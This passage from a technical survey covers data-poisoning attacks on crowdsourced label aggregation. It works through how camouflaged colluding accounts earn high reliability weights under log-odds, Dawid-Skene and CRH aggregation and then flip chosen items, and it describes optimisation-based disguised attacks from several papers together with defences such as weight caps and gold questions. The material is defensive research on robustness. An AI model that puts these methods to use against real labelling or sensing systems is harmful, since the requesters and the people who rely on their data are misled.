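Jagabathula and colleagues assume an honest majority, but Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar do not in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016). In their setting, workers rate the quality of items from 0 to 1, and the requester wants to select the best fraction β. Only a fraction α of the workers has to be reliable. The others may collude, with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. Reliable workers make independent errors and need only roughly agree with the requester about which items are better, so some can rate more harshly than others.

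If fewer than half the workers are reliable, the requester cannot tell from the ratings alone who is reliable. The dishonest workers could shuffle the list of items and give each item the rating that a reliable worker would give the item now in its place. The two groups' ratings would then be equally consistent. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore have the requester rate a few randomly chosen items after all the workers have finished.

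The method has three steps.

1. The requester assigns items to workers at random and collects the ratings.
2. An algorithm estimates each worker's list of best items, including items the worker never rated. It looks for lists that match the ratings and follow only a few distinct patterns.
3. The requester's own ratings give each list a score. The algorithm averages the best-scoring fraction α of the lists and rounds the result to a single set of items.

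Let A be the table of n workers' ratings of m items, with zeros for missing ratings. In the second step, the algorithm finds a table M of numbers between 0 and 1 that maximises the sum of A_ij M_ij. Each worker's row in M may sum to at most βm. The nuclear norm of M (the sum of its singular values, which tends to be small when the rows follow few patterns) may be at most (2/(αε))√(αβnm), where ε is the error the requester will tolerate. The limit on each row prevents a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half the items when honest workers give them to a tenth.

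The reliable workers' lists should form one large group, and at most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist. A limited number of ratings from the requester is enough because they only have to identify the right group.

For equal numbers of workers and items, the theorem requires

- at least C/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each worker
- at least C′ ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) ratings from the requester

where C and C′ are constants that the theorem does not specify. Then, with probability at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the truly best ones. Neither number grows with the size of the job.

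The number of ratings required can still be very large. Suppose half the workers are reliable, the requester wants the best tenth of the items, and ε is 0.1. If both constants were 1, each worker would have to supply 800,000 ratings and the requester about 5,300. Halving ε would multiply the number of ratings per worker by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requester's figure is close to optimal but the workers' figure probably isn't. The result is better read as a proof that the requester can still find good items when most workers are dishonest than as an estimate of how many ratings to collect.

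The guarantee covers camouflaged attackers. Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly reject the assumption that adversaries are less accurate than reliable workers on every item, because it would exclude most strategic behaviour. But the guarantee concerns the average quality of the selected set. If a requester selects 100,000 items from a million, an average loss of 0.1 allows 10,000 worthless items in place of perfect ones.

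The requester's own ratings are unlikely to expose a small attack. If the attackers target five items out of a million, a random sample of 5,300 misses all five about 97% of the time. If the sample does include one, a single disagreement among thousands of ratings barely changes a list's score.

### Adversaries just below half the crowd

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, return to a crowd with an honest majority. They start from the one-coin model, in which each worker has the same chance of error on every item and errs independently of the others, but they let almost half the workers depart from it. Those workers' chances of error may vary by item, and their errors may be correlated in any way, including perfect collusion. This model covers a camouflaged attacker, whose chance of error is near zero on most items and equal to one on the targeted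 items.

A dishonest share of one half is a natural limit for a method that uses only the workers' labels, because a dishonest group as large as the honest one can label just as consistently. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) can in principle tolerate a larger share, but it assumes that adversaries ignore the honest workers' responses.

A limit on the adversaries' share of the crowd does not limit their share of the labels on each item unless enough workers label that item. Suppose 40% of the crowd are camouflaged attackers, the honest workers are always right, and the requester assigns workers at random. The attackers then hold a majority on a given target 35% of the time with three labels, 25% with 11, and about 2% with 101. Estimates of reliability would not help on the target, because both groups have perfect records on all other items. The honest workers are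 certain to hold a majority only if more than 80% of the crowd labels the target, because otherwise the attackers could supply at least half of its labels.

### Low average error and a few chosen items

Suppose a theorem guarantees that at most 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong. A requester may accept 100 scattered mistakes in a set of training images, but an attacker who wants five particular products to pass a safety check needs only five. To rule out even one such mistake through the average alone, the requester would need an error rate below 0.01%, meaning no wrong answers at all, which honest mistakes usually make impossible.

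The hard penalty limits the number of wrong items rather than the average, which is more informative when there are few attackers. It still does not protect any particular item, because the limit is the same however important the wrong items are. The theorem also measures success by the number of items corrupted, but an attacker with one target may be willing to leave the others uncorrupted.

In the example with 12 items and two honest labels on each, suppose there are only two attackers. One labels 11 items wrongly, and the other wrongly labels only the remaining item, the target. Every item now has conflicting labels, so each honest worker receives two units of penalty. The attacker on the target receives only one, and the aggregator accepts the false answer. The theorem allows these attackers to cause up to four wrong answers, and here they cause one. The other 11 false labels changed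 no answers, but they raised the honest workers' penalties enough to decide the target. Majority voting would have chosen the correct answer for the target, which had two honest labels and one false one.

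## Why one highly weighted attacker can outvote several honest workers

Majority voting gave the right answer on that last target because every worker had one vote, regardless of their record. Under a weighted rule, one worker with a good record can count as much as several others, and for the log-odds weight we can easily calculate how many.

Suppose that every honest worker has accuracy p and that m attackers each have a measured accuracy q. On one item, let d be the margin, the honest votes for the true answer minus the honest votes against it. The attackers all give the same false answer. Honest votes on opposite sides cancel, which leaves d votes for the truth. The false answer wins

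- under majority voting, if m > d
- under log-odds weighting, if m ln(q/(1 − q)) > d ln(p/(1 − p)).

If the honest workers differ in accuracy, the right-hand side of the second condition becomes the difference between the summed log-odds of their two opposing groups, consistent with the general inequality in *Online Mixture of Experts*.

The amplification, ln(q/(1 − q)) / ln(p/(1 − p)), is the number of honest votes that one attacker's label can cancel.

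| Honest accuracy p | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Amplification is largest on hard jobs, where honest workers are often wrong. An attacker may still reach 0.95 on such a job if it has no gold questions, because q then only measures agreement with the aggregate. An attacker who can see the other workers' labels can predict most of the aggregate answers without knowing the truth.

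### Four votes to one

Suppose five honest workers each have an accuracy of 0.7. On the target item, four of them give the true answer and one makes a mistake. An attacker with a measured accuracy of 0.95 gives the same wrong answer. Majority voting keeps the true answer, by 4 votes to 2. Log-odds weighting gives each honest worker a weight of 0.847 and the attacker a weight of 2.944. The false answer then wins with a total weight of 0.847 + 2.944 = 3.79, against 4 × 0.847 = 3.39 for the true one.

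The aggregator's arithmetic is correct. If the sixth worker really were right 95% of the time on items like this one, the minority's answer would have about a 60% chance of being correct, and choosing it would be the best decision. But the aggregator wrongly applies the 95% to this item, which the attacker is certain to answer falsely.

The attacker pays for this weight by keeping a clean record. Over 100 items, a measured accuracy of 0.95 allows five visible errors. More generally, an attacker who labels N items can outvote a margin of d only if the visible errors number fewer than

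N / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^d).

With 100 items and p = 0.7, the attacker can make up to 29 visible errors and still outvote a margin of one, 15 for a margin of two, 7 for three, 3 for four and 1 for five. To outvote any larger margin, the attacker must make no visible errors.

Each failed lie lowers the attacker's reliability score, so the attacker should avoid lying about items whose final answer they can't change. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an item with 100 votes for one answer and 2 for another.

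### Successful lies count as correct answers

False answers that succeed in flipping an item don't lower the attacker's reliability score, because the aggregator scores each worker against the answers it reaches after the attack, as the Dawid-Skene formulas of Miao and colleagues show. Each flipped item therefore raises the attacker's weight and lowers the honest majority's, which can allow the attacker to flip more items.

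*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a simple aggregator in which this feedback is easy to follow. The aggregator takes a weighted vote on each item, scores each worker by the share of their labels that match the current answers, recalculates the weights, and repeats.

Suppose the five honest workers and the attacker all label the same 100 items, and the loop uses log-odds weights. Each honest worker is right on 70 items. The attacker is right on 95 and lies on the other five, which are the targets. On four of the targets, four honest workers are right and one is wrong, with a different worker wrong each time. On the fifth target, all five are right. Suppose also that the loop starts with the correct answer to every item, which is the best possible start for the requester.

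| Pass | Attacker's labels that match | Attacker's weight | Combined weight of all five honest workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 2.94 | 4.24 | The four split targets flip |
| 2 | 99 | 4.60 | 3.68 | The unanimous target flips too |
| 3 | 100 | infinite | 3.45 | Nothing changes |

The attacker ends with a perfect record, and the requester accepts five false answers, including one for an item that every honest worker labeled correctly. Majority voting would have got all five right.

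Yet majority voting would have made more mistakes in total. With honest workers this inaccurate, it would get about ten of the other 95 items wrong, if a coin toss settles ties. The weighted vote gets nearly all 95 right because the highly weighted attacker answers them accurately. A requester who checked a random sample of the answers would probably conclude that the weighted vote was the better rule.

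Sensor networks have a similar weakness. *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) reports that several iterative weighting algorithms resist colluding attackers much better than simple averaging does, but are still vulnerable to a more sophisticated collusion attack. It proposes giving the algorithm a better starting estimate. That can help when the loop starts from bad answers, but the loop in the example above already started from perfect answers.

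### Why requesters weight workers anyway

An attacker gains from log-odds weighting only by looking more accurate than the honest workers. If the attacker's apparent accuracy q is below the honest workers' accuracy p, the amplification is less than 1 and the attacker has less influence than under majority voting. When honest workers are 70% accurate, this happens once more than 30% of the attacker's labels are visibly wrong.

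The naive attacker is wrong so often that reversing its labels helps the aggregator find the true answer. Suppose three of five honest workers choose the true answer, while the other two and two naive attackers choose the false one. Majority voting accepts the false answer by 4 votes to 3. If the aggregator has measured each attacker's accuracy at 0.05, it gives each a weight of −2.94. This counts their labels in reverse, and the true answer wins by a weighted vote of 8.43 to 1.69.

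*Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* describes a trial that combined trivia answers from thirty smartphone users with answers from six simulated attackers. Under CRH, attackers who always chose the runner-up answer ended with very low weights, while disguised attackers ended with high weights compared with the normal users.

Weighting can also fail against naive attackers if there are enough of them. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, as a crowd grows, majority voting on yes/no items gets almost everything right if the workers' average accuracy is above one half, and almost everything wrong if it is below. If honest workers have an accuracy of 0.7, the average drops below one half when naive attackers make up more than about 29% of the crowd. A weighted loop that starts from majority answers would then start with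 mostly false answers and give the honest workers negative weights.

Attackers can also exploit negative weights by reversing the camouflaged attack. An account that labels 95 of 100 items incorrectly and then labels the target correctly adds 2.94 to the false answer's score. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this but also discards the evidence in the naive attackers' labels.

With numerical ratings, the size of a lie matters as well as the number of lies. In *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, Laureti, Moret and colleagues analysed a rater who inflates the rating of one object and rates every other object honestly. They compared two ways to weight each rater, 1/V and the gentler 1/√V, where V is the average squared difference between the rater's ratings and the current estimates.

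For a concrete case, take 100 raters and 100 objects. The cheater's honest ratings have a variance of 1, and everyone else's have a variance of 9. Their formula gives these increases in the object's final score:

| Cheater inflates the rating by | Weight 1/V | Weight 1/√V | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The steep weight is the most exposed to moderate cheating, but a very large lie lowers the cheater's weight so much that it has less effect than a smaller one. Laureti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Yes/no items lack this protection because every lie on them is the same size.

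### Capping the weight

The simplest way to limit amplification is to cap each account's weight. Under a cap of W, one account can cancel at most W / ln(p/(1 − p)) honest votes, however good its record. With p = 0.7 and a cap of 2.5, that is just under three votes, and the true answer wins the four-to-one example by 3.39 to 3.35. But two capped accounts together can still cancel almost six votes.

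Some weighting rules limit how many honest votes one worker can outweigh. For yes/no items, *Error Rate Bounds* recommends a linear weight of twice the estimated accuracy minus 1. This is double the cautious weight that Berend and Kontorovich use for small samples, and it gives the same results. In the four-to-one example, the true answer wins by 1.6 to 1.3. One attacker can cancel at most 1/(2p − 1) votes from honest workers with estimated accuracy p, which is 2.5 votes when p is 0.7.

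The linear weight may reduce accuracy only slightly when all workers are honest. In the paper's simulations with 31 honest workers, it was about as accurate as the log-odds weight. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when the workers' accuracies are known, a linear weight never raises the probability of error by more than 1/16.

They also analyse a Bayesian weight, which starts from a prior belief about each worker:

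w = ln((a + k) / (b + n − k)).

Here k is the number of correct labels out of n, and the requester chooses a and b. With both set to 1, ten correct labels out of ten give a weight of 2.40 instead of infinity. This limits a newcomer's influence, but an attacker can still earn a high weight by labeling more items correctly first, since a hundred out of a hundred give 4.62.

Under CRH, the number of honest workers an attacker can outvote depends on the divisor used to normalize disagreements. Suppose each of the five honest workers has 30 disagreements with the current answers and the attacker has 5, for a total of 155. Dividing by the total gives each honest worker a weight of ln(155/30) = 1.64 and the attacker a weight of ln(155/5) = 3.43. The attacker can then cancel only about two honest votes, so the correct answer still wins when the honest workers split four to one in its favor. If the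 divisor is instead the largest number of disagreements for any worker, each honest worker's weight is ln(30/30) = 0, and the attacker alone decides every item.

### When each rule is safer

A cap limits a real expert as much as an attacker with the same record, so the requester has to weigh the risk of underusing an expert against the risk of trusting an attacker. Suppose five workers label each item. Four are honest and have an accuracy of 0.7 each. The fifth has a measured accuracy of 0.99 and is either a genuine expert or a camouflaged attacker who lies on the targets.

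| Rule | Wrong answers if the fifth worker is an expert | Targets lost if the fifth worker is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.0% | 100% |
| Log-odds, capped at 2.5 | 1.6% | 76% |
| Majority voting | 8.6% | 35% |

The four honest workers alone would have got 22% of the targets wrong. The cap keeps most of the benefit of a real expert, but it protects only the targets that all four honest workers get right. Lowering the cap below 1.69 would not offer another compromise, because with five workers it would give the same results as majority voting.

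Collecting more labels reduces the danger under both rules. The next table shows how often the aggregate is wrong on a target when one attacker with a measured accuracy of 0.95 lies about it. Honest workers again have an accuracy of 0.7, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Honest labels on the target | No attacker | Majority voting | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 44% | 100% |
| 8 | 13% | 19% | 45% |
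| 20 | 3% | 5% | 11% |

With three honest labels per item, the attacker decides the result for every target under log-odds weighting. A requester who can afford only that many labels and fears an attack on particular items is safer with majority voting or a low cap on weights, though both allow more ordinary mistakes. If the likely attackers are careless or lie on most items, weighting is safer as long as honest workers still win the first vote on most items. Later experiments compared these rules under attack on real data sets.

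With twenty honest labels, the average margin is eight votes. A single account could overturn that margin only if it made fewer than one visible error in about 880 labels. Three accounts together could overturn it if each made five visible errors per hundred labels.

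## The disguised attack as an optimisation problem, 2018

An attacker can use the condition in the previous section to work out whether a lie about one item will succeed at a given weight. Choosing 250 labels is harder, because every honest label strengthens the lies and every failed lie weakens them, so all the choices depend on one another. In two 2018 papers, Miao and colleagues turned this choice into an optimisation problem and used a computer to search for the labels. *Attack under Disguise*, from April, targets Dawid-Skene, and *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, from June, targets CRH.

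### The attacker's problem and the aggregator's

In the Dawid-Skene version, the attacker controls a few accounts whose items have already been assigned, so it chooses only their labels. It cannot influence the honest workers, but it knows every label they gave and which aggregator the requester uses. Miao and colleagues assumed this much knowledge to measure the worst case. They suggest that an attacker could learn the labels by eavesdropping on the traffic between the workers and the server.

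The attacker tries to maximise

(number of items whose answer changes) + λ × (sum of α̃ + β̃ over the attacker's accounts).

Here α̃ and β̃ are the two accuracies that Dawid-Skene estimates for a malicious account, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to looking reliable. An item counts as changed if Dawid-Skene's answer with the malicious labels differs from its answer without them.

The attacker chooses the malicious labels, and the aggregator estimates the answers and the workers' accuracies by fitting the Dawid-Skene model to everybody's labels. Because the fit depends on the malicious labels, the attack is a bilevel optimisation problem. The outer problem is choosing those labels, and the inner problem is fitting the model.

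In the experiments λ was 1, which makes the reliability term very small. With two accounts, the term can add at most 4 to the total, while each changed item adds 1. The attacker therefore gives up hardly any changed items to appear reliable. The term matters mostly on items that the attacker cannot change anyway, where it favours the honest answer because the choice of answer does not otherwise affect the total.

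### Making the problem smooth

An account that gives 277 yes/no labels has 2²⁷⁷ possible answer sheets, or about 10⁸³, which is too many to try. The usual alternative is to calculate how a small change in each label affects the objective, then adjust all the labels in the direction that improves it. That doesn't work here because the objective has jumps and the labels can't take values between yes and no.

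Miao and colleagues replace the count of changed items with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Let ω be the probability that Dawid-Skene gives to label 1 without the attackers, and ω̃ the same probability with them. The answer changes when ω and ω̃ lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Each item now contributes

1 − 1/(1 + exp(−θ(ω − 0.5)(ω̃ − 0.5)))

to the objective, with θ set to 100. For an item that had ω = 0.9 before the attack, the contribution rises as follows.

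| ω̃ with the attackers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

They also let each malicious label take any value from 0 to 1 and treat it as the probability that the account answers 1. At the end, values above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

The search alternates between two steps.

1. Round the current malicious labels, add them to the honest ones, and run Dawid-Skene's expectation and maximisation steps until they settle.
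2. Hold the resulting answers and accuracies fixed, and move each malicious label a little in the direction that raises the objective. A label that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearer end. This is called projected gradient ascent.

It stops when the labels barely move from one round to the next.

In the second step, two effects influence each label. The first favours changing the item's accepted answer, and it grows with the account's log-odds weight and is strongest where Dawid-Skene is nearly undecided. The second comes from the λ term and favours the answer Dawid-Skene currently accepts.

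Suppose an account has 277 labels, half of them on items whose true label is 1, and both its accuracies are 0.9. On an item where ω was 0.7 and ω̃ is now 0.6, the formulas give a pull of 2.2 towards lying and 0.001 towards agreeing, so the account lies. On an item where both probabilities are 0.999, the pull is about 3 × 10⁻¹² towards lying and 0.007 towards agreeing, so the account gives the accepted answer.

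### Results on smiles, products and tweets

Miao and colleagues took three sets of labels from real workers and added simulated attackers. In the first set, workers had judged whether the smile in a photograph was a Duchenne smile, a smile of real enjoyment. The other two were the product pairs and the tweets that Zheng and colleagues had used to compare aggregators. Each attacker labelled randomly chosen items, as many as the average honest worker labelled. Every result is an average over 50 runs.

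| | Smiles | Products | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,134 | 8,315 | 1,000 |
| Honest workers | 64 | 176 | 85 |
| Honest labels per item | 8.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Labels per attacker | 277 | 142 | 235 |
| Answers changed by 3% malicious workers | 10% to 12% | at most 2% | at most 1% |
| Answers changed by 27% malicious workers | nearly 50% | at most 30% | at most 2% |

(The "at most" figures are the upper ends of the scales on the paper's graphs.)

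The paper compared the disguised attack with two simpler ones, in which malicious accounts either answered at random or always contradicted Dawid-Skene's original answer. The disguised attack did better in every case. With 27% malicious workers, the simpler attacks changed very few of the smile labels.

The product pairs had the fewest labels per item but changed less than the smiles, so the number of labels alone does not explain these results. At 27%, the attackers supplied about 3.1 labels per smile, 1.1 per product pair and 7.3 per tweet. The attack probably had little effect on the tweets because the honest workers mostly agreed about them, and plain majority voting was already right on 93%. Judging whether a smile is sincere is harder, and when workers are divided, the leading answer is ahead by only a small margin.

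Two attackers with 250 labels each changed the answers for more than 10% of the smiles, or at least 213. This is surprisingly many, because two random selections of 250 cover only about 471 different smiles. Either the attackers reversed the answers for about 45% of the smiles they labelled, or their labels shifted the honest workers' estimated accuracies enough to change answers for smiles the attackers never labelled. Both are possible under Dawid-Skene, and the paper does not distinguish between them.

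The change rate is also a poor measure of damage, because it includes wrong answers that the attack happens to correct. Attackers mostly change close items, where the original answer is most likely to be wrong. If Dawid-Skene gives its answers on 100 items an accurate probability of 60% each, reversing them all spoils 60 correct answers and corrects 40 wrong ones. All 100 items count towards the change rate, but the net loss is 20 correct answers. Miao and colleagues report no accuracy against known answers, so "nearly 50%" does not mean that half of the smiles ended up with wrong answers.

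A low change rate can understate the damage. Two percent of the product pairs is 166, and only about 1,000 pairs are the same product. If all the changes fell on those, the requester would lose about one in six of the matches the job was meant to find.

### High scores without high accuracy

When 5% of the workers were malicious, the disguised accounts received high values of α and β compared with the honest workers on all three data sets. Accounts that always contradicted the original answers received very low values, and accounts that answered at random received about 0.5. Miao and colleagues conclude that the attackers would pass for high-quality workers.

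That is true of Dawid-Skene's own estimates, but those estimates count successful lies as correct answers, and the paper includes no test with a separate detection method.

In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack with two malicious accounts on four data sets, including the product pairs and the tweets. They also scored every worker on ten gold questions, whose answers were already known. The disguised accounts scored much lower for reliability than the honest workers, so the disguise had worked only against an aggregator with no answer key.

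### Attacking CRH without a reliability term

The objective in the June paper is simpler because the attacker only maximises the number of changed items. It needs no reliability term because CRH computes each account's weight in the inner problem. An account with a low weight changes few answers, so labels that change many answers must already give their accounts enough weight. The λ term in the April paper is there for disguise and is likewise not strictly necessary for influence.

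The June paper also allows more than two answers per item. CRH represents each worker's answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others, and averages the lists using the workers' weights. A result of (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) means that workers with 60% of the total weight chose the first answer. Miao and colleagues left numerical items for later work, and Fang and colleagues studied them in 2021.

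The paper distinguishes two goals. In an availability attack, the attacker wants as many wrong or altered answers as possible and does not care which false answers win. Each malicious account chooses between the leading answer and the runner-up. In a target attack, the attacker wants a particular false answer for each item on a list. A target attack is harder because the honest workers may have given that answer almost no support.

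The malicious accounts in this target attack label only the target items, unlike the camouflaged attackers in the earlier examples. They earn their weight by agreeing with the honest workers on the targets that are hardest to change.

### Thirty phone users and nineteen questions

Miao and colleagues tested both attacks in the trivia trial from the previous section. The trial had 19 questions with four possible answers each, and the thirty phone users could skip any question. The simulated attackers submitted their answers after everyone else had finished and before CRH ran. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

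In the availability attack, each attacker answered ten questions chosen at random. The simple attack used for comparison always gave the runner-up answer. To change 20% of the answers (about four questions), disguised attackers had to make up just under 12% of all workers, compared with about 21% for simple attackers. With 30 honest workers, that is about four disguised accounts or eight simple ones.

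In another test, 10% of the workers were malicious and the number of questions per attacker varied. The disguised attackers changed 20% of the answers when they answered ten questions each, while the simple attackers had to answer 18 each to change the same share.

Disguise helped less in the target attack. With 10 or 15 target questions, it usually saved the attacker one or two accounts compared with always voting for the target answers. The attacker also needed more accounts to reach the same change rate with 15 targets than with 10.

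The trial is too small to support precise figures, since each of the 19 questions is worth more than five percentage points. The 20 runs varied the questions that each attacker received but kept the same honest users and answers, so the averages do not show how much the results would differ with another crowd. At least 10 of the questions were targets, so the trial did not measure the attack that should worry most requesters, which targets a handful of items among thousands.

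### Is the attack really optimal?

Both papers call their attack optimal, although the June paper calls it "(approximately) optimal" in its conclusion. Neither proves how close the search comes to the best possible attack.

The search's main weakness is that its second step holds the aggregator's results fixed while adjusting the labels. Suppose an account has an α̃ of 0.900, based on 138 items whose true label is 1. One more honest label on those items raises α̃ to 0.907 and the log-odds weight from 2.20 to 2.28, which gives the account slightly more influence on every other item it labels. The second step leaves out this gain, which the search includes only when it reruns the aggregator, after all the other labels have also changed. The search can therefore stop at a set of labels that no small change would improve, even though a very different set would do better.

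The shortcut matters more for CRH, which has no λ term favouring agreement. With the weights held fixed, the formulas push every malicious answer towards the runner-up, but the push is negligible on items the attack has no hope of changing. For an account with a twentieth of the weight on an item, the push is about 0.1 when the honest result is 0.55 to 0.45, and less than 10⁻²⁷ when the result is 0.9 to 0.1.

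Miao and colleagues start every malicious answer at the honest result and stop once all the pushes are below a threshold. On hopeless items the answers can thus stay on the honest side, where they started. The camouflage in this version seems to come from the starting point and the stopping rule rather than from any calculation of what agreement is worth. (If the search ran on until its equations balanced exactly, they would put the runner-up ahead on every item, which is the simple attack.)

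An exact check was feasible for the smallest case. One account that answers ten questions with four options each has 4¹⁰ possible answer sheets, a little over a million. A computer could run CRH on the 31 workers and 19 questions with each sheet in turn and find the best one. The paper reports no comparison with that optimum.

The measured change rates therefore show a requester only what one search method achieved, and a better method might achieve more. In the April paper, for example, three disguised accounts with up to 700 labels each changed the answers for at most 2% of the tweets. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tried a different attack on the same tweets, with five accounts that each chose half of the tweets to label. It reversed about 11% of the correct answers, averaged over eight aggregators. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is too wide to treat the 2%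 as a safety limit.

### When the attacker sees only some of the honest labels

An attacker who wants to use everybody else's labels has to obtain them and then submit last. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) describes the worst case as an attacker who knows both the aggregator and the other workers' answers. Many requesters could make this case unlikely by encrypting the traffic and hiding workers' answers from one another.

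In the April paper, Miao and colleagues also tested attackers who know the honest labels on anywhere from 30% of the items to all of them. The malicious accounts label only the items with known labels, and the search treats these items as the whole job. Three percent of the workers were malicious, or two accounts for the smiles, six for the products and three for the tweets.

The disguised attack changed more answers than both simpler attacks at every level of attacker knowledge, and its lead grew as the attacker knew more. On the smiles, the malicious accounts kept their high estimated accuracies even when the attacker knew only 30% of the items. But the change rate was modest however much the attacker knew, never exceeding 12% for the smiles, 2% for the products and 1% (ten tweets) for the tweets.

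This kind of partial knowledge still favours the attacker, who sees all of the roughly eight honest labels for each known smile and can tell exactly how close the vote is. An attacker who had intercepted the labels of 30% of the workers would have a few labels on many items and would often misjudge the margin. The attacker's accounts must also be able to choose items from the known part, whereas in the main experiments they received random ones.

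Some of the loss at low knowledge may come from greater overlap between accounts rather than from ignorance. Two accounts with 277 labels each cover about 518 different smiles when they choose from all 2,134, but only about 434 when they choose from the 640 known smiles.

The later test by Chen and colleagues was less favourable to the attack. The attacker again knew the honest labels on 30% of the items, and each malicious account labelled 30% of the items. The attacker had five accounts on the tweets and one on the product pairs. Chen and colleagues counted only correct answers that became wrong. They aggregated the labels with a form of weighted majority voting, although the attacker had prepared the malicious labels for Dawid-Skene.

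Under these conditions, the attack from the April paper reversed 0.04% of the correct answers on the tweets, or less than one tweet, and 0.12% on the product pairs, or about nine pairs. Its best result across the four data sets was 0.31%. On the product pairs, an account that gave wrong answers everywhere did slightly better, at 0.20%. The change of aggregator probably explains part of this drop, since labels that earn a high weight under one rule may not earn it under another.

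## Attackers who know less, tested on many aggregators, 2020 to 2023

Few attackers could intercept thousands of other people's labels or find out which aggregator a requester uses. From 2020 on, researchers tested attackers who know less and tried each attack on many aggregators instead of one.

In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues classify attacks by goal, knowledge and method. Their untargeted and targeted attacks correspond roughly to the availability and target attacks described earlier. A black-box attacker knows only its own items, a white-box attacker knows the aggregator and everyone's labels, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. The attacker either follows a simple rule or solves an optimisation problem like the one Miao and colleagues set up in 2018.

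Their simple rule has one setting, the disguise γ. A malicious account answers each item correctly with probability γ and incorrectly otherwise. The attacker doesn't need to see any other labels, but it must know the correct answers, because the simulated accounts never make honest mistakes. On a hard job, a real attacker would have to guess.

Tahmasebian and colleagues tested eight aggregators on the product pairs and the tweets:

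- majority voting
- the soft and hard penalties of Jagabathula and colleagues
- CRH, under the name PM
- Dawid-Skene
- BCC, a Bayesian relative of Dawid-Skene
- KOS, which estimates one reliability value per worker
- LAA-S, a neural network that compresses an item's labels into a single answer and learns by trying to reconstruct the labels from it

### Does a random disguise help?

When γ is zero, the rule is the naive attack. As the share of malicious workers rose to 60%, the accuracy of majority voting, the soft penalty and LAA-S at first fell almost linearly. Dawid-Skene, BCC, KOS and CRH resisted small numbers of attackers better, but their accuracy dropped to zero once the share passed 40% to 50%.

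The table gives the area under each accuracy curve from 0 to 50% malicious workers. A rule that was always right would score 50.

| Aggregator | Products | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| Soft penalty | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| Hard penalty | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| CRH | 30.9 | 34.1 |
| Dawid-Skene | 42.9 | 34.0 |
| BCC | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| KOS | 38.5 | 33.6 |
| LAA-S | 40.1 | 34.1 |

Weighting by reliability did not always help, even against the attack it should handle best. CRH did worse than majority voting on the products, and the eight aggregators performed almost equally on the tweets.

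To see what to expect when γ rises, suppose three honest workers, each 80% accurate, and one attacker label every item. Without the attacker, the three together would be right 90% of the time. The second row assumes that the aggregator knows everyone's accuracy exactly and uses log-odds weights.

| Disguise γ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 70% | 73% | 75% | 82% | 90% | 94% |
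| Log-odds weights | 100% | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Under majority voting, attackers who disguise themselves by sometimes answering truthfully only weaken their attack. The weighted vote can infer the right answer from an attacker who always lies. A little disguise removes that evidence, but accuracy never drops below the 90% that the honest workers would achieve alone. An aggregator that has to estimate the workers' accuracies can fall below 90%, because it will sometimes estimate them badly.

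The experiments used 30% malicious workers by default and followed the same pattern. With majority voting, disguise only raised accuracy. With the aggregators that model reliability, a little disguise lowered accuracy and more raised it again. Beyond γ = 0.7, every aggregator steadily improved. The differences were modest, on graphs whose scales start at 75% for the products and 88% for the tweets.

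Tahmasebian and colleagues attribute the dip to the aggregators' failure to recognise slightly disguised attackers. That fits KOS, whose estimates of the attackers' accuracy got worse as γ rose. It fits Dawid-Skene and BCC less well, because their estimates stayed accurate at every level of disguise. For those two, the loss of reversed evidence probably explains the dip better.

Random disguise is of limited use to an attacker because it spreads the lies over all items, so an account with γ = 0.7 behaves like a mediocre worker.

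### Lying only on the targets

The targeted version of the rule is true camouflage, because the accounts lie about every target and answer everything else correctly. Tahmasebian and colleagues targeted 20% of the product pairs and 10% of the tweets.

Adding attackers now raised overall accuracy, because most of their labels were right, but lowered accuracy on the targets. Dawid-Skene had scored best on the products against the naive attack, but it and BCC were among the worst at protecting the targets. LAA-S and the soft penalty protected them best. These results are the clearest experimental support for the earlier arithmetic, in which a good record on other items gives an attacker enough weight to decide the target's label.

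As the share of targeted items grew, accuracy on those items at first fell under all the aggregators. Under Dawid-Skene and BCC it eventually rose again, because an account that mislabels half the items no longer has a good record. On the product pairs, which had three honest labels each, the attack still succeeded when a large share of the items were targets.

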